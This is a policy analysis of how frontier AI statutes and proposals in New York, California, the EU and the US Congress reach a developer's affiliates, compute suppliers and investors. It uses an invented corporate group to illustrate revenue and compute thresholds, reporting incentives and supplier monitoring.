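New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Developers file the statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

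The statement must list some of the developer's owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the list covers everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. (A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if someone else's name is on the register.) If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

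OpenAI, which is private, would have to list both the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. If its shares were publicly traded, it would have to list neither, since each holds about a quarter of the company, which is below the ownership threshold for listed companies. Listed companies disclose large shareholdings under securities law, which may explain why their threshold is higher, but the safety regulator would then have to look for the information elsewhere.

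Some companies seem to satisfy both conditions. Google DeepMind, for example, is a private company with a publicly traded parent, and the section does not specify which percentage applies to it. The choice matters little for DeepMind, because the parent owns it, but it matters more in the invented group. If Labs and Parent are both private, Labs lists Parent at 80% and the cloud company at 20%. If Parent's shares are publicly traded, the 50% rule would mean that Labs does not have to list the cloud company, its main supplier of computing power.

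Neither list includes Compute or Ventures, because they own no part of Labs and the section does not require a developer to name its subsidiaries or sister companies. So an official in New York could see that Parent owns Labs without learning that Parent also controls a data-centre company and a fund. This omission matters because the $500 million test depends on affiliates' revenue. If a developer falls below the threshold because it left out an affiliate's revenue, it files no statement, and a statement would not have named the affiliate.

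A list of owners can also omit those who have power over a company without owning much of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the board, would not appear unless it beneficially owned a large enough interest. The section does not define "interest", so it is unclear whether the founders' narrow voting majority would make them owners of 50% once Anthropic is publicly listed.

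New York requires a developer to renew its statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else. If Labs sold its model to Ventures, the state would at least find out, but the rule would not stop the sale or make Ventures take over Labs' safety promises.

Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, describes filings on ownership and business information like New York's. Illinois also requires independent audits, which can reveal problems that a list of owners would not, such as a parent company overruling the safety team. But it is the developer that must undergo the audits, and an auditor who needed Parent's board minutes might have to rely on Parent to provide them voluntarily.

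### The European Union: whoever sells the model

The EU's AI Act covers whoever puts a model on the market, whereas the American laws cover whoever trains one. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

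A company that has never trained a model can therefore be the provider. If Labs trained a model and a sister company sold it in Europe under its own brand, the sister company would count as having had the model developed and would carry the legal duties. In California, the duties would stay with Labs. The European rule makes it harder to hide the developer behind a sales company. But the sales company may lack the engineers to test the model or the authority to stop its training, so it would need Labs' cooperation to comply.

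The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out how providers can meet the duties on systemic risk. The code applies to companies that sign it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have signed as providers of their own models, but signing does not make them responsible for OpenAI or Anthropic, in which they hold shares. The European Commission's power to demand documents about a general-purpose model also centres on the model's provider.

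European law has a useful method for counting affiliates, though the AI Act uses it only to identify small companies that deserve lighter treatment. The EU's general definition of a small or medium-sized business counts all of a controlled company's figures, and a proportionate share if the stake is at least 25% but does not give control. Suppose Parent reduced its stake in Compute to 45% and lost control. California's method would drop all of Compute's $400 million. The European method would count 45% of it, or $180 million, bringing the total for Labs' group to $530 million. The total would fall more gradually as Parent sold shares, and Labs would still be above $500 million.

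### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, a company would be a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue, and a large frontier developer only if they had more than $500 million. California has a revenue test only for large frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft left out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

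The sponsors then broke up the draft, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the package might reach a floor vote in December. OpenAI has endorsed only parts of the bill, including its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

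The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures developers by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test is a suitable measure for developers with little revenue but rich backers. It also means that an affiliate's spending can make a developer large. If Labs spent $800 million on training over three years and Compute spent $300 million securing the data centres for it, Labs would probably be large only if Compute's spending counted. As with revenue, the Act does not specify how to treat payments between the two. If Labs pays Compute for a training run and Compute spends the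 money on the run, the same dollars could be counted twice.

The bill keeps the June draft's odd definition of "affiliate", which, unlike California's, does not mention direct control. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this excludes a parent that holds a developer's shares directly but includes a grandparent. Parent owns its 80% of Labs directly, so it would not count as an affiliate. Compute and Ventures might not either, since there is no intermediary between them and Parent. A court would probably resist this reading, especially as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the thresholds as "measured with affiliates". The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the words "directly or".

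The definition matters more here than in California, because the bill imposes an obligation on affiliates. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. The order would bind the developer, "each affiliate of such developer", and their successors. It would also bind anyone else who knew of the order and acted together with them. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful one could bring up to ten years in prison.

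The order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it said otherwise, so Tuning could not fine-tune a copy of a suspended model and release the result. Labs also could not sell the model to Ventures and continue the suspended activity there. The Secretary could apply a restriction to particular persons, so an order might forbid Labs to let Ventures use a model while allowing other uses. This is the closest any of these texts comes to restricting dealings within a corporate group.

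A distant affiliate might fairly complain that it could be penalised for breaking the order without ever having heard of it. The order would take effect when the government served it on the developer. It would apply to outsiders only if they knew of it, but the bill sets no such condition for affiliates. The civil penalties, unlike the criminal ones, do not require wilfulness. Requiring the government to give notice of the order to any affiliate it wanted to penalise would add little burden.

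Outside emergencies, the bill's provisions on affiliates mostly require information. It adopts New York's ownership percentages, with the same uncertainty about private subsidiaries of listed parents, and raises the penalty to $10,000 a day. Very large developers would also have to give a licensed verification organisation access to the records and staff it reasonably needs. The organisation's report would have to describe any limits on its access. If Parent refused to hand over board papers, the refusal would at least appear in the report the government receives.

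The rules on ordinary audits are looser. A large developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but this prohibition doesn't mention affiliates. If Ventures owned a tenth of the audit firm and Labs owned none, the wording might allow Labs to hire it.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill's definition of a developer includes companies that own a model as well as those that train one. A state rule for a data-centre company that neither built nor owned a model might survive, because that company would not be a developer. The bill could leave states freer to regulate a developer's affiliates than to regulate the developer.

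The following table sorts the main texts by the four meanings of extending oversight. It covers what each provides for affiliates in particular.

| Text | Counting | Information | Duties | Restricted dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Revenue | None specific to affiliates | None | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Revenue | Larger owners, but not sister companies | None | None, though a model's sale triggers a new filing |
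| EU AI Act | Only to identify small companies | Mainly through the provider | Only if the affiliate is itself a provider | None |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Revenue and AI spending | Larger owners, and limits on verifiers' access | Obeying emergency orders | Possible under an emergency order |

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI has accepted wider oversight than any of these statutes imposes. Before its reorganisation in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because both protect charitable assets in their states. It made a series of commitments to them, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit foundation.

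Under these undertakings, the committee oversees safety and security practices for developing and deploying models at OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would have allowed. If OpenAI moved a training project into a new subsidiary, the committee would still have authority over it.

This authority covers only companies that the foundation controls, so it does not extend to Microsoft. It would probably also exclude a data-centre company that OpenAI owned equally with a partner. The arrangement works well for OpenAI because the committee is part of the foundation, which sits at the top of the group. If xAI made the same promise about the companies it controls, the promise would not cover its parent, SpaceX. A regulator that wanted to use the idea elsewhere would need the promise from the highest company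 in the group.

The undertakings also depend on a charity's particular legal position. The two attorneys general could withhold their agreement to the reorganisation, but they have no comparable leverage over a developer that has always been an ordinary company.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER Act's spending test resembles a proposal in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should target large AI companies rather than models selected by the computing power used to train them. For example, they suggest covering any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

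They argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Counting operations is also difficult, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. A company's spending is easier for officials to track and changes less abruptly.

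Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable research secret, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might own a model that acts skilfully without supervision and another that holds dangerous biological data, which are tolerable separately but not together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

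If this is right, it supports looking at affiliates too, because the biological model might belong to one company in a group and the more capable model to a sister company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention regulating "related entities acting in concert" but do not develop the point. Their sample statute applies its $1 billion test to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates.

They themselves raise the objection that this omission would let a developer avoid the law by dividing its research among several companies. If it set up three companies that each spent $400 million a year, their total would be $1.2 billion, but the law would cover none of them because each would spend less than $1 billion.

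Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, and they list four legal techniques for defeating it. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be easy to see. This second point is persuasive for a well-known laboratory that suddenly splits in three, but less so for groups that already have several companies for ordinary reasons, such as borrowing against a data centre or sharing its cost with a partner. Such a group's spending can fall into separate accounts without anyone acting in bad faith, and two of the four techniques would be of little use in that case.

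**Veil piercing** allows a court to ignore the separation between a company and its owners, usually so that someone the company has harmed can collect from them. Courts reserve it for serious misuse of the corporate form. *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, one of the cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, shows how hard it can be to obtain. A man had divided a New York taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. An injured pedestrian sued him personally, and in 1966 the state's highest court held that the complaint was insufficient as drafted. Dividing a business to limit liability was lawful in itself. Three properly run AI companies would have an even stronger defense. Courts also normally pierce the veil after the harm, when it is too late to require a safety framework, and doing so determines who pays without adding the companies' spending together.

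**Substantive consolidation** is a bankruptcy remedy in which a court pools the assets and debts of related companies and treats them as one company to pay creditors. In *Owens Corning*, the 2005 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a federal appeals court refused to do this. It required proof that the companies had disregarded their separateness so thoroughly that creditors treated them as one, or that their affairs had become too tangled to separate without hurting all the creditors. Three AI companies with their own bank accounts and clean books would easily avoid consolidation, and if they were solvent, they would not be in bankruptcy court.

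**The integrated enterprise test** comes from labour law and fits the problem much better. The National Labor Relations Board decides whether to treat separate companies as one employer by weighing four factors: how far their operations interlock, whether they share management, whether one office controls labour relations, and whether they have the same owners. In the case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the Supreme Court applied the test in 1965 to a radio station that belonged to a group. Counted as one enterprise, the group had enough combined receipts to exceed the Board's threshold for taking cases. An AI regulator would want to do almost exactly the same with three budgets of $400 million.

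The test would work well if the three companies shared researchers, code and a chief executive. It would work less well for Parent's group, because Labs and Ventures have the same owner but might have little else in common. The factor about labour relations would need replacing, perhaps with control over training runs and model weights. A test that weighs several factors also takes time to apply, and a developer in a borderline case could not be sure in advance whether the law covered it.

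Banking law uses a **common control** test, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use a simpler form of it. The test applies whatever the companies' motives. If one parent owned all three AI companies, their combined spending would be $1.2 billion and the law would apply from the start, without proof of abuse and before any disaster. This makes common control the best general rule of the four.

It fails when nobody controls all three companies. Suppose each had a different owner, and they agreed by contract to share research and train one model in stages. They would be acting together without being affiliates, and the integrated enterprise test might not apply to them either, since they would lack common ownership. To cover them, a statute would need something like Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase about acting in concert, applied to companies that jointly develop a model. The FRONTIER Act already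 uses similar words, but only to decide who must obey an emergency order, not whose spending counts.

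## Compute suppliers and their part in safety

While Labs trains a model, the model's weights are on other companies' machines. The cloud company supplies 70% of the computing power. Suppose Compute supplies the rest. Neither has duties as a host under state frontier AI laws, which bind only developers. Officials might still have good reason to deal with such companies directly if the companies could make mistakes that endanger the public and that a review of Labs would miss.

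### What a supplier controls

A compute supplier guards its data centres, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, runs the firewalls and separates one customer's work from another's. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the customer usually looks after the rest, including passwords, staff training and its own data. According to the paper, this arrangement would stop most opportunistic thieves if both sides did their part, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state.

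A reviewer who looked only at Labs could find a careless password policy, but would have a much harder time finding an unpatched server at Compute or a Compute technician who had copied a disk, because Labs itself may not know about either. Labs could produce Compute's security certificate, but that shows only that Compute had good procedures at its last audit.

Suppliers also know roughly how large their customers' jobs are, because they bill for them. Labs has copies of the bills, so if it is honest, it can tell a reviewer as much about the size of a training run as its suppliers could. If it hides or miscounts a run, the reviewer would need the suppliers' records to find out.

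A compute supplier chooses its customers. It might rent 20,000 chips to a company that no regulator has heard of, and a review of Labs would not reveal this because Labs is not involved in the rental.

A supplier can also stop work by closing the customer's account or cutting the power. It might fail to stop a model that is doing harm, or it might cut Labs off over an unpaid bill while Labs is still monitoring a released model. A reviewer could not learn from the contract whether the supplier's night staff could find the right machines in an emergency. According to Heim and colleagues, suppliers can easily close an account, but they cannot pick out one model among a customer's jobs without looking at its code or data. An emergency shutdown could therefore stop Labs' safety systems along with the dangerous model.

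Finally, safety tests use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers. If Labs rents from an outside cloud company, that company decides how much Labs gets in total, and Labs divides it up. Inside a group, someone above the laboratory may decide how the computing power is used, as managers at Alphabet can for Google DeepMind. Labs' records might show that its safety team asked for 2,000 chips and received 500, but not that Parent had told Compute to rent the other 1,500 to outside customers. A reviewer could then blame Labs for a shortage that Parent caused.

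### Suppliers as intermediaries

The idea of giving suppliers a formal part in AI oversight comes largely from Heim and colleagues. They proposed that governments use suppliers as intermediaries, just as banks already help governments detect money laundering and airlines help them check passengers' identities. Suppliers would secure the models they host, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers tell the government, and enforce the rules by limiting or refusing service.

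Suppose Labs must notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations. Labs asks the cloud company for a large cluster of chips and declares that it will train several small models. The cloud company checks who Labs is and who owns it, then compares the declaration with how Labs uses the chips. If the pattern looks like one very large run, the cloud company asks for an explanation and reports Labs to the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. Under a stricter version, the cloud company would refuse to provide the cluster until Labs proved it had notified the government.

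A compute supplier's part in safety depends on what it can learn without reading its customers' code. Heim and colleagues interviewed six suppliers and read the privacy policies of several, and found that suppliers already have most of the useful information.

| Information | Do suppliers collect it? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
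| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | The likely kind of job and its rough size | Yes, at some cost in efficiency |
| Activity of individual chips | Some do | A closer estimate of both | Yes, at some cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the job actually does | Not applicable |

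A supplier estimates the size of a job by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use and the fraction of top speed that the customer achieves. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% of top speed, to reach 10^26 operations. The supplier's estimate is only an upper limit on the size of any one job, because the customer may have used the same chips for several smaller jobs.

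Suppliers have a harder time telling what kind of job a customer is running. Researchers trained a program on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computer at MIT, and it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that suppliers could match this in practice. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of machine, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Newer training methods probably make this harder. When a developer improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which looks a lot like serving paying customers.

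A developer can also divide its work between suppliers. Suppose Labs pretrains a model on the cloud company's machines with 0.84 × 10^26 operations and does the later training on Compute's machines with another 0.36 × 10^26. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither supplier sees a job above the threshold. Heim and colleagues replied that the next generation of models would need about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer trying to hide such a run would have to spread it over more than ten suppliers, and few companies have enough chips. This was a good answer in 2024, when the threshold was only slightly above the largest existing runs. But developers now use several suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, as Anthropic does with its six partners, so someone has to add up the suppliers' records even when nobody is hiding anything.

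### What governments have adopted

The US government was already working on customer identification when the proposal appeared. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule under executive orders issued by President Trump in 2021 and President Biden in October 2023. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce's rule also covered data centres that run machines for a single client, and it made American companies responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024).

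Biden's order separately required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if its internal network was fast enough. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identification rule was still a proposal that March, according to AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

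Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend identification to large domestic customers, since an American company could also build a dangerous model. American policy has instead concentrated on foreign customers, especially Chinese ones, through export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls issued in the last days of the Biden administration. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, without the rule, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power as a service. However, Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that BIS warned suppliers they could face enforcement if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone was using their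 chips to train models for companies based in China.

A much stronger rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An overseas data centre with controlled American chips now needs a licence to provide computing power above a set limit to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about an eightieth of the 60,000 chips estimated for a frontier training run. A data centre in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H100 chips to DeepSeek, for example, would need a licence.

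The rule also applies when an unrestricted customer trains or provides models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A data-centre operator may therefore have to find out who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the company shipping it chips knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

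In effect, the rule makes some suppliers keep records, verify customers and enforce restrictions, as Heim and colleagues had in mind. But its purpose is to keep computing power away from particular countries. It does not require suppliers to check whether a customer has tested its model or can keep the weights safe, and it does not cover an American developer training in an American data centre.

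The government has scaled back its security requirements. From October 2024, overseas data centres that passed a thorough review could obtain advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, the review covered their physical and cyber security. The November 2026 rule ended that programme and a control on exporting model weights that BIS had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

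The new rule may not survive in full. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations, because the supplier ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services. Congress has not passed it, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule without that law.

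Scientists advising the United Nations have been more favourable to the original idea. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and suppliers check for the notification before providing the computing power. The board calls this technically feasible but leaves the political questions to others.

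### Who has a reason to report a breach

An intermediary is useful only if it will report its own customers. Heim and colleagues concede that this is doubtful when the supplier and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties. They write that there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both sides profit when AI development moves quickly.

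The strength of the incentive depends on the companies' ownership. Suppose Labs starts a run without disclosing it as required, and its supplier notices. Reporting this to the regulator would delay Labs' next model and cost Labs $100 million. If the supplier keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that officials will find out anyway and fine the supplier. These figures are invented and leave out conscience, reputation and any fine on Labs.

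An independent cloud company with no stake in Labs would lose nothing from the delay, but Labs might take its business elsewhere if the company reported. If the contract is worth $50 million in profit and there is an even chance of losing it, reporting costs the company $25 million on average. Silence costs it 10% of the fine, so reporting pays only if the fine is above $250 million. The cloud company in the invented group would be more reluctant to report because it owns 20% of Labs and would also bear $20 million of the cost of the delay. For that company, the fine would have to be above $450 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53, by comparison, is $1 million per violation.

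Requiring all suppliers to report every large job would help the independent company considerably. Labs would have no reason to switch suppliers, since any other supplier would have to file the same report, and filing it would not amount to an accusation.

An independent supplier may still depend heavily on one customer. SpaceX reportedly earns more than a third of its revenue from Anthropic, which gives it a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. It also has a reason to report Anthropic, because an investigation could benefit SpaceX's own laboratory, xAI. A regulator that received a report from SpaceX would have to consider both motives.

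The owners of Compute, the jointly owned data-centre company, want different things. Parent owns 80% of Labs and 55% of Compute, so it would bear $80 million of the cost of the delay but only 55% of a fine on Compute. It would prefer silence unless the fine was above about $1.45 billion. The owners of the other 45% of Compute have no stake in Labs. They would bear almost half the fine and none of the cost of the delay, and Labs is unlikely to leave a supplier that its parent controls. So they should want Compute to report even if the fine is small, provided they find out what has happened. A regulator could make them more likely to find out by requiring Compute's compliance staff to report directly to the directors whom the outside owners appoint.

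If Labs ran its own data centres as an in-house division, the same owners would bear the whole cost of the delay and the whole fine, so the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. This is lower than the figure for Compute, whose owners could leave partners to pay nearly half of the fine. But nobody inside the company would have a financial reason to object. The division would have no outside shareholders or board of its own, and it might not even invoice for the computing power it provides. In practice, the regulator would depend on an individual employee coming forward, and SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection might not cover a data-centre engineer.

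An in-house division also tends to know more than an outside supplier, because its company can let it see the code and data. It may therefore be better able to recognise a breach but have less reason to report it.

Independent suppliers are also uncommon at the frontier. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rising costs will confine frontier training to the largest technology companies and developers in "compute partnerships" with them. If so, regulators will rarely encounter the independent suppliers for which the proposal works best.

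Heim and colleagues suggest remedies for affiliated suppliers, including direct inspections, whistleblower schemes, rules that keep suppliers sufficiently independent, and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. They also argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". Of these remedies, inspections would change the calculation most directly. If they raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, each of the fines above could be a fifth as large.

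Some checks would not rely on the supplier's honesty. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The inspector would learn nothing about the work itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions power meters that detect tampering. Experts disagree widely about the feasibility of more ambitious systems that would build verification into the chips. For use between rival states, the board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

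### The case for dealing with suppliers directly

The argument that officials should have powers over suppliers themselves can be set out in five premises:

1. A supplier's conduct can cause a serious safety failure or leave one undetected.
2. A review of the developer alone would miss some of these failures.
3. Suppliers will not reliably correct or report them.
4. Officials could find them by questioning or inspecting suppliers.
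5. Cheaper methods would not work as well.

The risk of theft alone makes suppliers matter, because a thief who enters through Compute's systems gets the same weights as one who enters through Labs', and Labs might never learn how it happened. The division of capacity between safety work and products is a weaker reason, because Labs' own records would usually show a shortage, and a reviewer could then ask Parent about it.

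Contracts are the most obvious cheaper method. Labs could require the cloud company to meet a security standard, report any break-in within a day, admit Labs' auditors and answer the regulator's questions. Labs knows its models better than any official, so it may choose better terms than an official would. Similarly, under the November 2026 export rule, a supplier shipping chips that do not need a licence must tell the recipient that renting out too much of the chips' computing power to restricted companies would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

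But contract terms help only if the customer is willing and able to enforce them. Labs is unlikely to sue Compute while Parent controls both companies, and a small developer that badly needs chips may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. A customer that wants to hide a training run will not pay its supplier to monitor for one. Conditions set by chip makers have a similar weakness. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, but that nobody knows how well this has worked. Contracts therefore reduce the need for direct oversight when an independent supplier has a careful customer, but do little to replace it within a corporate group.

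Another alternative is to rely on existing security rules. American cloud companies that hold health or defence data must already protect it, and those that serve federal agencies go through FedRAMP, a government programme with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. To avoid repeating inspections, a safety regulator could check that a recent certificate covers the machines Labs uses, accept it, and examine only what it leaves out.

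There may be a lot left to examine in AI companies' security. Belfield applied a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Defence against states requires the fourth and fifth levels. Companies may have improved since then, but a certificate designed for ordinary government data would not prove that they had.

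Customers' confidentiality is a more serious objection, because suppliers promise not to read their customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to make suppliers read this material, so their proposal relies on records of billing, power and network traffic. These records can still be sensitive, since a competitor might infer from a sudden rise in power use that a new model is coming. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers exchange information, with privacy protections, to detect runs that a developer has divided between them. It would be safer for each supplier to report only to the regulator, which would add up the totals, because suppliers such as Google and SpaceX have laboratories of their own.

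Developers may also worry about how a government would use the information. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that made Microsoft provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. These fears are a good reason to limit what officials may collect and how they may use it, but a weaker reason to collect nothing, because a government determined to spy on a supplier probably has other legal powers to do so.

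The hardest problem for officials who look for failures through suppliers is that suppliers see only part of a developer's work. An outside supplier may know that Labs used 50,000 chips for two months, but it cannot tell whether Labs ran the safety tests it had promised, or what data it used. Some recent chips have a protected area in which a customer could prove that it ran a particular test without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated this method in commercial use. Until someone does, inspecting suppliers can support a review of the developer's own testing but cannot replace it.

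Suppliers also differ in how much they can see. Some data-centre companies only provide space, power and cooling for servers that their tenants own. Robson (2025) observes in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* that such companies may have assumed export controls were not their concern, and advises them to learn which chips they house, who has access to them and for what purposes. Such a company can reasonably answer for its guards, its locks and how much electricity each tenant uses. If a safety rule also required it to decide which tenants were training frontier models, the company would mostly be guessing.

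## Parents, investors and investment arms

A parent company or investor may never work on a model, but it can decide how much money the developer has and when the developer must pay its bills. This gives officials a reason to look beyond the developer only if related companies can put it under financial strain and that strain weakens its safety commitments. A review of the whole group must also find the cause early enough to help, in cases where a review of the developer alone would miss it. There is fairly good evidence that suppliers and investors can strain a developer's finances, but much less that financial strain makes a developer careless about safety.

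### What large investors receive

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to explain three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC published the findings a year later in a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

The cloud companies received significant equity and rights to some of the developers' revenue. To varying degrees, they also obtained consultation rights, exclusive or preferential treatment, and possible influence through board seats. The developers got discounted computing power but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The investors also got access to intellectual property and to data about the developers' finances and model performance.

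The FTC staff were studying competition, so they did not set out to learn whether any investor had influenced a safety decision. But some of the terms matter for safety too. An investor with consultation rights can regularly argue for an earlier release. The staff also warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers. That would make it harder for the developer to ignore an investor that is also its supplier.

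The report has limits as evidence. The staff combined or anonymised confidential terms, and they cautioned that a given term might not apply to every partnership. Their confidential evidence stops at September 2024. Two commissioners dissented in part, as the title of *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates.

The sums have since grown much larger. The FTC staff listed public investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. Google has now committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, six companies that make or sell chips or computing power (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

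The investors' formal voting power has not grown with their investment. Microsoft's share of OpenAI has shrunk, and Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes were converting into nonvoting preferred shares (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

The same accounts show a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing power. It expires around May 2029, thirty months after Anthropic's listing. If Amazon's data centres ran late, Anthropic could be short of chips and credit at the same time. Amazon could cause this without intending to and without a vote on Anthropic's board.

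### How an investment returns as sales

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for the arrangement in which a developer spends an investor's money on that investor's services. Suppose the cloud company in the invented group acquired its 20% of Labs this year by paying Labs $500 million for new shares. In return, Labs agreed to buy $400 million of computing power from the cloud company every year for five years, whether or not Labs needs it. Labs has $250 million of other costs, including $50 million for safety testing and security. Its revenue last year was $300 million, and it expects this to double.

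| First year | Revenue doubles | Revenue stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $600 million | $300 million |
| Cloud contract | $400 million | $400 million |
| Other costs | $250 million | $250 million |
| Cash used | $50 million | $350 million |
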